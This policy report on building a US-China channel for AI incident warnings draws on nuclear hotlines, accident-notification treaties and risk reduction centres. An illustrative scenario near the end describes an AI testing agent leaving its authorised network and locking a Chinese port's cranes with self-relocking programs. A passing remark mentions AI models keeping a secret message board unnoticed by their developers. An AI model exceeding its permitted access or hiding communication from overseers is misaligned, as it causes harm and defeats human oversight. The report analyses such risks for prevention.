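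For now, the arrangement also depends on the two leaders getting on well. According to Ng, Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". The Geneva dialogue ended when one of its two presidents left office.

The governments may have settled some of these points privately, and they would normally keep details such as staffing secret. Two months is also a short time for such negotiations, since the DTL took four years from formal proposal to signed agreement.

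### A useful start?

In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, sees the summit's results as an attempt to make good relations less dependent on the two leaders, citing the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management. The presidents did agree to create such contacts, but the AI channel will do little for stability until people are working on it.

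The agreement's modesty can also be an advantage. AI Safety in China, a newsletter, quotes a Tsinghua University scholar who considers a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and would focus on a few narrow areas where both countries clearly share the risk, such as communication about AI incidents. Kelly and colleagues argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before the first AI crisis. A channel could help to create that habit if officials used it regularly.

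Christopher LaRoche, who wrote about the plan for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thinks crisis contacts are worth having and cites those between Washington and Moscow. But EconoTimes reports his objection that the United States and China have no shared criteria for when to send a warning and no common understanding of how to respond to one. Without these, he argues, either side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

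Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* doubts that the governments can agree on such criteria soon. It discusses a proposal by the industry analyst Paul Triolo for a crisis management mechanism in which they would define red lines on matters such as cyber operations, model theft and the use of AI by third parties. Brookings considers this more than anyone can reasonably hope for in the next phase of the dialogue. The September agreement shows that the two governments could at least agree to have a channel. But they have published no red lines, which would require each of them to say what it considers dangerous.

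Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could hinder even that. His proposal is realistic about what the governments might agree to now, but it would not help much in a serious incident, when the most useful facts are often sensitive.

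## What would make a channel hard to suspend?

Nothing that Washington or Beijing has published would stop either from suspending the AI channel during their next dispute over another issue. Precedents from nuclear safety, arms control and older diplomacy suggest six ways negotiators could make the channel harder to suspend. Each addresses only some of the reasons channels go silent.

### A duty to report accidents

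A reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, early on 26 April 1986. Moscow did not announce the accident until the evening of 28 April, after radiation had set off alarms at a nuclear power station in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away. Five months later, governments meeting in Vienna adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986).

The duty begins when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that may cross a border and could affect another country's safety. It covers private operators as well as the state's own reactors and waste plants. The state must "forthwith notify" the countries that may be affected, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The first notice gives the nature of the accident, its time and, where appropriate, its exact location. The state must then promptly provide details,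 including the cause, the likely course of the release, the weather and any protective measures. Every member must also name a contact point available around the clock.

These terms help officials who lack facts or permission. Their government only has to send the data it has at the time, and the cause may be "assumed or established", so even the officials in Beijing who had five conflicting reports about the EP-3 could have sent a notice. An official who sends a notice is also carrying out a treaty, which is easier to defend to superiors than a personal decision to contact a foreign government.

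The weak point of the duty to report is that the state that has the accident decides whether it could matter abroad. Japan reported to the IAEA about the Fukushima power station on the first day of the accident in March 2011, but it could hardly have hidden that accident. In autumn 2017 monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied an accident there, and no other government took responsibility. The amounts that reached Europe were too small to endanger health, so Russia could also have argued that the duty did not apply.

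Courts are little help during an emergency. A member can take a dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice only if consultations have not settled it within a year, and states may opt out of these procedures when they join. The main pressure on a government to report is that its neighbours have radiation detectors and will soon find out anyway. Other countries would not detect many AI incidents until a model had reached their systems, by which time a warning would be late.

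An AI agreement could copy the wording on private operators, so that each government had to report incidents at its own companies. Each government would need a domestic law requiring those companies to report incidents to it first.

Withdrawal from the convention also takes effect only a year after a member gives written notice. The *Agreement on Reciprocal Advance Notification of Major Strategic Exercises* (1990), under which Washington and Moscow tell each other about one large nuclear exercise a year, requires twelve months' notice too. China, by contrast, called off the MMCA talks in a single announcement. With a similar notice period, a government angry about a visit to Taiwan could not lawfully withdraw until long after the visit. However, it could still stop sending messages without withdrawing.

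### Centres that never close

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in September 1987 to set up their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. An American group led by Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner had wanted the centres to help manage crises and discuss nuclear doctrine. As Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023) recount in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, Soviet negotiators insisted on a strictly nuclear role, and the centres mostly carried notices that treaties required. In the first year, the American centre exchanged 1,800 messages with Moscow.

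The American centre is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the defence ministry. According to an archived description by the NRRC, American watch officers work in three eight-hour shifts, with at least one Russian-speaking officer always on duty, and follow written procedures for each notification. Staff test the line to Moscow with human contact every two hours, more than 4,000 times a year. TIME reports that the link uses both satellites and undersea cables, and that the American centre has two backup sites.

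This arrangement deals with the problem of permission better than any other, because nobody has to ask a minister whether to answer. Gottemoeller and Zhukov describe the notices as "in essence preauthorized", since the two governments have already agreed on what to send and in what form.

The centres can also carry unscheduled messages. On 11 September 2001 the United States raised the alert level of its forces, and Russia might have read this as preparation for an attack. The military link from the Pentagon was down because a hijacked plane had hit the building. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, used the centre to tell Moscow that the alert was "not directed at Russia".

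A harder test came in February 2023, when Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons. Russia said it would return only if Washington stopped supporting Ukraine's defence. The centres had exchanged 2,073 New START notices in 2022, the first year of the war, but Russia stopped sending them after the suspension. Washington considered the suspension legally invalid. It kept sending its own notices for three months, hoping Russia would resume, and then stopped too. American officials told TIME that Russian notices of all kinds would probably fall below a tenth of their 2019 level.

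The centres stayed open and their staff kept testing the line. Both governments also committed to keep giving notice of ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. The US Department of State's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) adds that the United States was still sending notices of major exercises. New START expired in February 2026, but the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that Russian officials have restated their commitment to giving notice of launches and to nuclear crisis communication.

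The notices Russia kept sending had a different purpose from those it stopped. Most New START notices helped each side check that the other was obeying the treaty, so by withholding them Moscow denied Washington information about Russian forces. A launch notice keeps the other side from mistaking a test for an attack. Russia would be the target if the Americans made that mistake, so it has a selfish reason to send one. It could also keep sending launch notices without appearing to give way on New START, because they came under a separate agreement. This is a good argument for putting AI warnings in their own agreement, separate from the exchanges on testing methods that Bessent expects.

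It is harder to say how much the centres have reduced the risk of war. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think the centres have been effective but admit that there is little public evidence of it. An AI centre might also have too little to do. The nuclear centres always had messages to exchange because governments move and test missiles whether or not anything goes wrong. Cyber notices are a closer precedent for AI, and the American centre's figures show only 26 of them from 2017 to 2022, including those exchanged with European partners. An AI centre would need other regular business, perhaps notices of large cyber exercises that could look like attacks.

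Beijing would have to let duty officers handle such messages without asking permission each time. Gottemoeller and Zhukov expect this to take some persuasion, since the Chinese government is used to constant oversight from above. But China already has a launch notification agreement with Russia, so it can send routine notices to a foreign military when its leaders want to. However, according to the Congressional Research Service, China reportedly gave the United States little advance notice of a submarine-launched missile test on 6 July 2026.

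### Regular technical meetings

Shortly before the talks of September 2026, Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, proposed a standing forum modelled on the MMCA. They wrote it for IAPS, where Karson Elmgren also wrote *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* with Clarissa Koh. The proposed forum would have four functions:

- agreeing on definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents
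- sharing information routinely about risks, incidents and each country's own rules
- setting procedures for notifying the other side of an incident
- consulting and reviewing what happened afterwards

A coordinating group under appointed representatives would oversee subgroups of technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity specialists, both military and civilian. The governments would introduce it in phases.

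Meetings like these would mostly help with missing facts. They would do nothing on the day of an incident, but an engineer who has already agreed with his Chinese counterpart on what counts as a loss of control can describe one quickly, and the counterpart is less likely to misread him. The review after an incident could also give both sides a place to discuss fault without reporters present.

Godek and Elmgren argue that Washington and Beijing can sustain a dialogue if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in it. China cancelled the MMCA meetings in August 2022 even though they were regular and narrow in scope. The working group had last met in December 2021 and did not meet again until April 2024, according to DoD's *Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) Working Group* (2024). A 28-month gap would be worse for talks about AI than for talks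 about ships, because the definitions the two sides had agreed on could be badly out of date by the time they met again.

The military maritime talks have since been more reliable. Reuters reported meetings in April and November 2025, despite serious trade disputes between the two countries that year. The U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2026) hosted another in May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2026) reports that the latest took place in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November and that the two sides also agreed on the agenda for 2027. The talks continued through a trade dispute but not through a crisis over Taiwan. The AI talks are part of the trade negotiations, so a trade dispute might stop them even if a crisis over Taiwan would not.

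China never renounced the MMCA, which made it easier to restart the meetings. This counts in favour of a formal agreement, but it did not help anyone who needed the channel in 2023. The notification procedures would have to keep working when the meetings stopped. In the proposal, both belong to the same dialogue, so a government that cancelled the dialogue might assume the procedures were cancelled too. The agreement could prevent this by stating that the procedures remain in force even if the dialogue is cancelled.

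### Keeping it apart from the armed forces

Elmgren and Koh would house an AI incident channel in civilian agencies, because military institutions are especially likely to be disrupted when political relations worsen. They point out that in 2022 China cancelled the military talks around the DTL, and the line became unusable as part of the same protest, although China never formally suspended it. A channel run by civilian agencies would at least not be among the military contacts that a government might cancel in protest.

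In one version of Elmgren and Koh's plan, the State Department would run the American end, with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main point of contact with AI developers. The Chinese foreign ministry would run the other end with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Elmgren and Koh hope the regulator could pass a notice to technical staff before it went up the political chain. That is optimistic, since the regulator is also a Communist Party body and the party could forbid it from doing so.

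The events of 2022 are also the best evidence that housing the channel in a civilian agency is not enough to protect it. After Pelosi's visit, Beijing's countermeasures included suspending talks on climate change, a shared danger unrelated to the armed forces. In 2014, China had withdrawn from the cybersecurity working group over the US indictment of its hackers. Keeping the AI channel separate from military contacts protects it from a protest aimed only at the Pentagon, but Beijing can suspend civilian contacts too if it wants to make a bigger protest.

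A civilian channel can also fail to reach the people who need the message. In January 1995 Norwegian scientists told the Russian foreign ministry that they were about to launch a research rocket. The notice never reached the defence ministry, for reasons still unknown. Russian radar crews detected the launch, and President Boris Yeltsin put the country's nuclear forces on high alert. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think a notice sent through the Russian risk reduction centre would have prevented the scare, because that centre is inside the defence ministry. The American centre is also linked to the military, because its deputy director is a serving officer, though its director comes from the State Department. An AI channel would need a similar link to the military in both capitals.

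Godek and Elmgren would leave military AI in the physical world, including autonomous weapons, to the MMCA, the Defense Policy Coordination Talks and the DTL. China cancelled or refused to use these contacts in 2022 and 2023. If it did so again, the civilian channel might stay open while the two governments had no channel for asking about an autonomous drone.

The AI channel is currently closer to the trade talks than to the military talks, so it needs to be separated from tariff disputes. The two governments could give the channel its own offices and budget before the trade truce runs out in January.

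### Low-profile officials and unofficial talks

The ambassadorial talks that began in the 1950s lasted until 1971 with little publicity, and Freeman and McFarland think low-profile meetings between designated officials could serve a similar purpose today. They also suggest a nonpolitical coordinator attached to the National Security Council, who would stay when the administration changed and could talk to Beijing during a crisis. This would help leaders who fear looking weak, because few people would know that the coordinator had called. Cancelling the meetings would also be a less effective protest, because the public would not have heard of them.

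A coordinator would also give the channel someone to keep it going after an election. The Geneva dialogue ended because nobody had that job after the 2024 election, and nobody clearly has it now. Asia Society finds that no single American institution is clearly responsible for testing AI models, deciding on their release or talking with other countries about AI risk.

It is hard to decide how senior the people running a channel should be. In May 2023, while the Chinese defence minister was still not talking to Austin, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, met China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, in Vienna. They kept meeting, and NCAFP (2026), an American organisation that runs unofficial talks, wants the two governments to resume a similar channel. Sullivan and Wang could speak for their leaders, but their channel depended on them personally, and Sullivan left office with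 Biden. A career official might stay longer. He could pass on facts about an escaped model, but he could not promise that his government would hold back from retaliating.

Unofficial contacts are even harder to suspend, because governments do not run them. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University hold a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security. Two foundations fund it, and it has produced a glossary with parallel American and Chinese definitions, updated in January 2026, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) credits mutual interest, not trust, with keeping the dialogue going through tense periods. Brookings is describing its own project, but the glossary shows that the participants have kept working. Other people make visits independently. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren,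 2026) describes a visit to China to discuss loss of control over AI, about two weeks before Trump's summit there.

Such people are useful before an incident. In 2020 they told the Pentagon what Chinese officials were afraid of, and Milley knew what to say. They would be much less useful while an AI agent was moving through a bank's network, since they have no log files and cannot make commitments on anyone's behalf. Chinese participants may also find it risky to talk to Americans while their government is deliberately keeping quiet.

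Unofficial talks need money as well as permission. Freeman and McFarland complain that Washington has largely dismantled the Wilson Center and the U.S. Institute of Peace, which used to support such talks. Both worked at the Institute until it closed, so they are not neutral, but the loss does leave fewer places where the talks can continue.

### Passing the message through somebody else

A government that will not speak to its rival may still speak to a third party. The nuclear accident convention makes this an ordinary procedure. A state that has an accident may notify the IAEA instead of its neighbours, and the agency must then inform the states that may be affected, including any rival the state will not contact itself.

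Suspending a channel run by an international body also affects relations with all its members, not just one rival. China could cancel the MMCA talks in 2022 as a message to Washington alone, but if it stopped reporting nuclear accidents to the IAEA, it would offend every other member, including its friends. In Korea, the UN Command's line to the North's army was still in use in autumn 2026, when none of the lines to Seoul were working, although the North had previously ignored that line too for five years.

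A relay works only if the receiver believes the messenger. Before China entered the Korean War, one of the warnings to Washington came through India's ambassador in Beijing. American officials distrusted him and discounted it. A relay that both sides trust can do better. The Congressional Research Service lists the spring of 2025 among the times the United States has helped reduce the risk of war between India and Pakistan. India disputes the American role, but it would probably do so even if the help had been considerable.

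No organisation has a role in AI like the IAEA's in nuclear energy, and Washington and Beijing are too far apart on global governance to agree on a new one soon. Elmgren and Koh prefer a purely bilateral channel, which has fewer competing agendas. An organisation that relayed warnings would also learn any secrets in them, such as an unfixed software flaw. The nuclear convention allows a state to supply details in confidence, but spies would have more reason to seek details of a software flaw than the wind forecasts shared after a nuclear accident.

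The two governments could arrange for a neutral country with competent engineers to relay a short notice if the direct line went unanswered. The relay would add some delay, and the receiving government could ignore this notice too, but it could not claim later that nobody had tried to tell it.

### What a rule can do to an unwilling government

All six options face the same objection, that no rule can make a government communicate if it wants to stay silent. Miller points out that leaders can ignore hotlines when it suits them. Russia stopped sending New START notices even though Washington insisted that the treaty still bound Russia. The wording of a commitment can also make it impossible to enforce. ChinaTalk gives the example of the 2015 promise by Xi and President Barack Obama not to support hacking to steal trade secrets. The promise covered only theft intended to give companies an advantage,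 and neither government trusted the other to judge intent. A duty to warn about AI incidents should therefore depend on what a system has done, because a rule about intent would lead to the same dispute.

The objection is correct if the aim is to make suspension impossible. A more modest aim is to make suspension harm the government that does it, so that governments do it less often. Suppose a government has ten quarrels with its rival, and suspending the channel would be worth 1 unit as a protest in the mildest, 2 in the next and so on up to 10 in the worst. The government will suspend the channel in all ten if doing so causes it no harm, but only in the three worst if the harm equals 7.5 units.

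Unfortunately, an accident is likely to be most dangerous in those three. A channel could stay open for years and close in the week when both governments needed it. But governments can lose more by suspending a channel when the danger is greater. Johnson and Kosygin found their hotline more valuable as the danger grew, and so did the Indian and Pakistani generals. If an AI system were damaging both countries, both governments would lose more by suspending the channel than they would in a calm year. If it were damaging only one country, the other government would not have this reason to keep talking.

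A channel can be harder to suspend if the government suspending it would lose information it needs every day, as Russian pilots in Syria would have, or would have to break a specific promise. The September agreement, for example, could have said that the AI channel stays open when other contacts stop. Beijing could still have closed the channel, but it would have had to name it and explain why, instead of letting it lapse along with the other contacts.

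It may also help to give an angry government something else to cancel. Moscow publicly suspended the Syria agreement while its officers kept answering the calls. If Beijing could protest by canceling a meeting of the AI dialogue, it might leave the incident channel open. This only works if the dialogue and the channel are legally separate.

A duty to notify would also make silence more alarming, because the other side would expect an answer, as in the example of the stray missile. The government would therefore have more reason to send a notice after an accident, but an innocent failure to send one, because of an unstaffed office for example, would be more dangerous than before.

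Washington could make its side of a channel slightly harder to suspend by passing a law. According to the Congressional Research Service, H.R. 8086, a bill before Congress, would write the American risk reduction centre into statute so that an administration could not let it disappear. A similar law for an AI centre would prevent a repeat of what happened to the Geneva dialogue, but it would not stop China from choosing not to answer.

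None of the six options removes Beijing's suspicion that a reliable channel encourages American patrols, but that suspicion matters mainly for autonomous weapons. The table compares the options on the other causes of silence. It also includes the risk that a channel lapses after a change of government, because the Geneva talks ended that way. The ratings are rough.

| Option | Missing facts or permission | Punishment | Leverage | Fear of fault or blame | Lapse after a change of government |
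|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to notify | Strong: partial facts are enough, and the duty replaces permission | Some: silence breaks a treaty, and leaving takes a year | Little | Some: a required notice looks less like a confession | Strong |
| Staffed centres with routine traffic | Strong: staff have standing permission | Some, if both sides need the traffic | Little: Russia withheld notices to press its demands | Little | Strong, if staff and budget are permanent |
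| Regular technical meetings | Some: shared definitions and familiar counterparts | None: meetings are easy to cancel | None | Some: a private review afterwards | Some |
| Separation from the military | Little | Some: protects against purely military protests | None | None | None |
| Quiet coordinators and Track 2 | Some: another route for facts | Some: cancelling them attracts little notice | Little | Some: leaders stay out of sight | Some: depends on who stays and who pays |
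| Third country or international body | Little, and it adds delay | Some: a break with an international body offends its other members | Little | Some: no direct call to the rival | Some |

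## What would make a warning easy to send and to answer?

Before an official can warn a rival about a runaway AI system, he has to find out what happened, decide whether it is serious enough to report, get the wording approved and translated, and persuade his superiors that the message won't read as a confession. The official who receives it has to decide whether it is genuine and whether he may reply. The two governments could do most of this work months before any incident.

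### The first message

The first message should be in writing. The designers of the 1963 hotline chose text to give leaders time to think. Text would also suit an AI channel between Washington and Beijing because the Chinese political system, as Fortune (2023) put it, "makes no room for individually directed, real-time talk between rival generals". A Chinese officer can accept a text and pass it to his superiors, but on the telephone he has to say something. Text is also better for server addresses and exact times, which an interpreter could easily garble. A voice call is more useful later, when both sides have the same facts and want to judge each other's tone.

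The sender then needs to know that the message has arrived. CATALINK, a proposed emergency network for the leaders of nuclear-armed states, would send a receipt once the recipient's device had decrypted the message, according to its founding report, *Last Chance* (2020), by the Nautilus Institute, the Stanley Center for Peace and Security and Technology for Global Security. If the device sends the receipt automatically, the duty officer doesn't need permission to acknowledge the message, and the sender can tell a refusal to answer from a dead line. After the radar incident of December 2025, a Chinese spokesman used Japan's acknowledgement of a radio message against Japan. The agreement should therefore state that a receipt proves only that the message arrived. Some leaders may still dislike receipts because they could no longer pretend that a message never came.

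*Last Chance* estimates that entering, sending, translating and reading a message would take about ten minutes at best. To save time, each pair of governments would store "anticipatory" messages that they had agreed on and translated in advance. In an AI incident the bigger saving would be in approval. If ministers approve the wording beforehand, the duty officer only has to fill in the blanks:

- when the incident began and when the sender noticed it
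- what the AI system is doing, and to which networks
- server addresses or other traces that the receiver can look for
- what the sender has done to stop it
- when the next message will come

The form should probably not include a statement that the incident was an accident. A duty officer can't know whether one of his own country's intelligence agencies ordered it, and a denial that turned out to be false would make later notices less believable. Elmgren and Koh suggest basing a template on existing ones, such as the OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents*. The OECD designed its framework to help policymakers understand incidents and emerging risks, so negotiators would have to shorten it for use in an emergency.

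A clause saying that a warning is not an admission of fault would partly address the fear of blame. Each government would promise not to cite a warning as proof of responsibility, and not to publish it without the other's consent. The clause should not rule out compensation, because a government whose port has lost a week's trade won't give up its claim. The United States paid for the damage to China's embassy in Belgrade while maintaining that the bombing was a mistake, so two governments can settle compensation even when they disagree about intent.

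Such a clause would not protect an official from his own superiors, which is the fear Victor Cha described to The Christian Science Monitor. Each government would also need its own rule against punishing anyone for sending a notice that proves unnecessary.

### Which incidents, and who decides

A duty officer with a form still needs to know when to use it. Elmgren and Koh define an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires "an urgent large-scale response". They exclude slow problems, such as a gradual decline in a system's performance. A high threshold makes sense because a lower one could produce too many warnings. By May 2026 the OECD's public monitor had listed about 14,900 AI incidents and hazards, according to a conference presentation, *Operationalizing AI Governance Before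 the Incident*. Sending warnings for just 1% of them would have meant about 149 warnings.

The trouble with this definition is that officials may learn only afterwards how large a response was necessary. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 hardly required a large-scale response, so an American officer applying the definition could have kept quiet about it. It would be easier for him to apply triggers based on facts he can check:

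- an AI system is running without permission on a network in the other country
- somebody has copied the weights of a model that its developer considered too dangerous to release
- an armed machine has lost contact with its operators near the other side's forces

Technical experts from both countries would have to write the real list, perhaps in the subgroups that Godek and Elmgren propose, and revise it as models change. Officers should also be free to send a notice about something that isn't on the list.

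The people on duty need to understand what they are reading. Elmgren and Koh point out that the existing hotlines lack specialists who can describe an AI incident and judge how much it matters. An officer without that knowledge could pass a message on accurately and still not know whom to alert. Staffing one desk around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or just over four full-time people before holidays and illness. A desk that always had both an AI engineer and a Chinese speaker would need about ten. Software could reduce this number. *Strengthening Nuclear Crisis Communications* (Steins, 2025) cites someone with experience at the American risk reduction centre who described efforts to use AI for translation and threat monitoring. A person should still check the translation, especially if the model that produced it might be involved in the incident.

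The duty officer will have nothing to send unless a company calls him. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for AI must report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on its severity. They must follow up every four weeks until they resolve it, and send a final report within 60 days after that. The reports include the chain of events and a root cause analysis. This is reasonable for a regulator who wants to prevent the next incident, but much too slow for a warning, given that one criminal group took over a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

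Under a faster rule, the company would telephone a government desk within, say, an hour of finding it had lost control of a system, and send the analysis later. Companies would probably call sooner if nobody could use the call against them in court. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that runs channels for companies to share information about threats and weaknesses, takes no part in mandatory incident reporting, so the government would have to run the desk itself.

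### Tests, drills and forged messages

In 1965, a farmer in Finland cut the Washington-Moscow cable while ploughing. Regular test messages reveal a fault like that before anyone needs the line. *Last Chance* recommends a daily test signal and a network that carries encrypted traffic all the time, because an emergency network that nobody uses is unlikely to work when needed. Constant traffic also hides real messages, since an outsider watching the line would see no sudden burst. Leaders who worry about looking weak could then send a warning without outsiders noticing.

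Drills, unlike equipment tests, check whether the duty officer is allowed to answer. The CATALINK planners want senior decision-makers to rehearse alongside the operators. Some drills should be unannounced, and both governments should record how long it takes to get a receipt, a human reply and a useful fact. Unofficial groups already hold similar exercises. In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank that now runs CATALINK, held one in Geneva on nuclear crisis communication, with diplomats, policy experts and technologists. An unofficial exercise can reveal mistakes in a procedure, but not whether a Chinese duty officer would be allowed to follow it.

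Several kinds of people might forge an alert. Criminals could use one to make a port disconnect its own computers, and a third government could use one to start a quarrel. *Last Chance* describes these precautions:

- The two sides exchange secret encryption keys in person before any crisis.
- Operators prove who they are with a password and a physical security key.
- An agreed distress code warns that somebody may have compromised the system.
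- Each government can build its own device from a published design, so that neither has to trust the other's hardware.

The device would be a simple computer with as few parts as possible. An AI channel should have a similar terminal, separate from any network that an escaped agent could reach. The problem also affects older links, and *Lost Signals* (Murphy, 2026) discusses whether leaders can still trust the nuclear hotlines as new technologies threaten them.

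If no receipt arrives within a few minutes, the sender should try a second route, and then perhaps a neutral country. The Institute for Security and Technology (2024) notes that Beijing often turns to third-party mediators, as it did in the early 1970s before formal talks began.

### Three proposals

Ruhl proposed an AI incidents hotline in June 2024, just after the Geneva dialogue. He had concluded in an earlier study that the most important pairs of rivals already had hotlines, and that it was more urgent to learn why China doesn't answer. Under his AI proposal, the two governments could therefore either build a new line or explicitly agree to discuss AI incidents on the lines they have.

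Ruhl would add an "AI Incidents Measures Agreement", modelled on the 1971 US-Soviet accord on nuclear accidents. It could require each government to tell the other about major training runs and new military systems that use AI. The channel would then be used regularly, but the notices would also reveal each country's upcoming capabilities, which neither government seems likely to share now. Ruhl warns that setting up a hotline is not enough, since "both parties will actually have to use it".

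Elmgren and Koh published their provisional recommendations soon after the Beijing summit of May 2026. They argue that existing channels fall short in speed, expertise, protocols and resilience. Their channel would carry technical facts, but not intelligence or arguments about who was responsible. It would have three tiers, based on the Frontier Model Forum's distinction between sharing information, reporting an incident and responding to one. They prefer the word "notification" to "reporting", which sounds like regulation. Bessent later described the American proposal as a "notification mechanism", according to Associated Press' *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China* (2026).

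Participation would be voluntary. Elmgren and Koh expect that China might ask for concessions in return for taking part, and think the best protection against that is for both governments to see roughly equal risks. They find some evidence of this in China's 2025 national emergency plan, which lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

CATALINK is older and has a different purpose. It would let the leaders of nine nuclear-armed states, and perhaps five of NATO's other members, exchange short texts when normal communications have failed. Each device would connect to a mesh network, in which messages pass from one relay to the next and go around any relay that breaks. *Last Chance* put the cost at $10-12 million for a prototype device and $18-22 million to develop and test the network, or about $30 million in all. CATALINK's planners expected to launch it after about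 two years of work on the network. In 2025 Steins still described CATALINK as a concept, and his report recommended asking Russian and Chinese engineers what they think of the design.

| | Ruhl | Elmgren and Koh | CATALINK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Both governments, including their militaries | Civilian agencies with technical staff | Leaders and nuclear commanders |
| Subject | Civilian and military AI | Urgent technical facts about AI incidents | Nuclear crises, and possibly other disasters |
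| Duty to send | Yes, for some planned activities | None | None, but users agree how quickly to reply |
| Form of message | Left open | Standard template | Short text, partly written and translated in advance |
| Protection against forgery | Left open | Left open | Keys exchanged in person, identity checks, distress codes |
| Main weakness | Says little about procedure | An official can always choose silence | Solves a technical problem that has seldom been the cause of silence |

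The proposals mostly complement each other. Ruhl is the most helpful on autonomous weapons, Elmgren and Koh on who should talk, and the CATALINK planners on how to protect a message. None proposes an explicit no-fault clause, although Elmgren and Koh come close by keeping responsibility out of the discussion.

Elmgren and Koh's voluntary channel would be easier to negotiate than a duty to notify, but it would give a nervous official less protection from blame. Each government could partly fix this by ordering its own duty officers to send a notice whenever an agreed trigger occurred. The order would be domestic, so neither side would have to sign a binding treaty.

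CATALINK's designers had a detailed plan in 2020 that any nuclear-armed state could afford, but no government has adopted it. This is consistent with the work of Kelly and colleagues, from the same institute, who emphasize a habit of talking.

### Repairs that Washington can make alone

The American government could start on many of these features without China's agreement. Morris and Marcrum argued in 2022 that another hotline would give "false hope" and that Washington should first repair its own procedures. They want officials to have a rehearsed chain of command and to prepare what the government will say in public. For AI, this would mean deciding which desk a company calls, who may approve a notice, and who receives one from Beijing.

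Asia Society similarly says of both countries that the leaders' endorsement "produces a channel rather than a process" if no agency can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise the next step. An American officer, for example, might receive a clear Chinese warning and have nobody to pass it to.

Another part of Morris and Marcrum's advice fits AI accidents badly. They want Washington to treat crisis communication as a kind of deterrence, using it to signal American resolve instead of to solve the problem. That may suit a confrontation over Taiwan, but a message about an escaped American AI agent has to help Chinese engineers stop the agent, and a show of resolve would make the message look like a threat.

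### Six hours at a port

Suppose an American software company uses an AI agent to look for security flaws in a shipping firm's network, with the firm's consent. It is 2 pm in Washington and 3 am the next day in Beijing. The agent follows a link from the firm's network into a Chinese port's network and locks the computers that schedule the cranes. It leaves behind programs that relock each machine when staff restart it. Nobody in the American government knows about the test.

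With an ordinary hotline like the DTL, the first six hours might go like this:

| Hour | What the American side knows | What the Chinese side knows | What they send |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the agent seems to be working normally | The cranes have stopped, perhaps because of a software fault | Nothing |
| 2 | A company engineer sees that the agent has left the shipping firm's network, and stops it | An intruder using servers in the United States locked the computers | Nothing |
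| 3 | The company's lawyers are discussing whether they have to tell anyone | The port has told the authorities, and security officials suspect a state attack | Nothing |
| 4 | Government officials read about the port in the news | The machines lock again after every restart | The American embassy asks the foreign ministry what has happened |
| 5 | The company looks for the right person in government and reaches one | Officials are discussing how to retaliate | Nothing |
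| 6 | Officials know which company it was and argue about the wording of a message | Leaders arrive at work and read that the attack came from America | Washington asks for a call, and Beijing has 48 hours or more to respond |

In this version, nobody breaks a rule. The lawyers would probably find that the company doesn't have to report, because the California and New York laws apply only to far greater harm. But Chinese leaders may see the request for a call as another attempt by the United States to talk its way out of trouble.

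With the features described above, the first hour is the same. Then the company's engineer calls a number he already has:

| Hour | What the American side knows | What the Chinese side knows | What they send |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The engineer stops the agent and tells the government desk when it started and which servers it used | An intruder using servers in the United States locked the computers | The American duty officer sends the first notice, and an automatic receipt comes back |
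| 3 | The company is reading the agent's logs, and the cause is still unclear | The port's engineers find that the addresses in the notice match their own records | The Chinese desk asks how to stop the machines locking |
| 4 | The logs show which programs the agent left behind | The engineers know what to remove, but officials still suspect an attack | The American desk sends removal instructions |
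| 5 | The logs show that the agent also reached a second port | The second port disconnects before its cranes stop | The American desk corrects its first notice, which had named only one port |
| 6 | The company has a partial explanation | Some cranes are working, and leaders have a written account before they decide what to do | Both desks agree on a time for a voice call |

The Chinese officials have good reason to stay suspicious in the fourth hour. With the invented numbers used earlier for cyber intrusions, an attack would still be more likely than an accident after an explanation alone. Removal instructions that work should be more convincing, because an attacker who sends them gives up the attack. If senders provided them after 80% of accidents but 1% of attacks, the probability of an attack would fall from 95% to about 19%. An attacker who only wanted to demonstrate the capability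 might still send them.

The channel could fail at several points. The company may not notice the accident, as OpenAI did not notice its models' secret message board for weeks, or its lawyers may stop the engineer from calling. If the same accident happened in the week of a visit to Taiwan, the Chinese desk might send only its automatic receipt. The port would have the first notice, including the server addresses, but its engineers could not ask for help. The American desk should therefore send the removal instructions without waiting to be asked.

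A death at the port would be harder to handle. If a crane dropped a container and killed a worker, Chinese leaders might want to condemn the United States publicly, and somebody could leak the notice as proof of guilt despite the no-fault clause. The desks could keep exchanging facts but could not control what leaders said.

The features might also work less well for a warning from China to the United States. A Chinese company would probably call the Cyberspace Administration of China. If the staff there needed approval to send a notice abroad, Washington might not hear about the incident until the next day.

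### Too many alerts, leaks and lies

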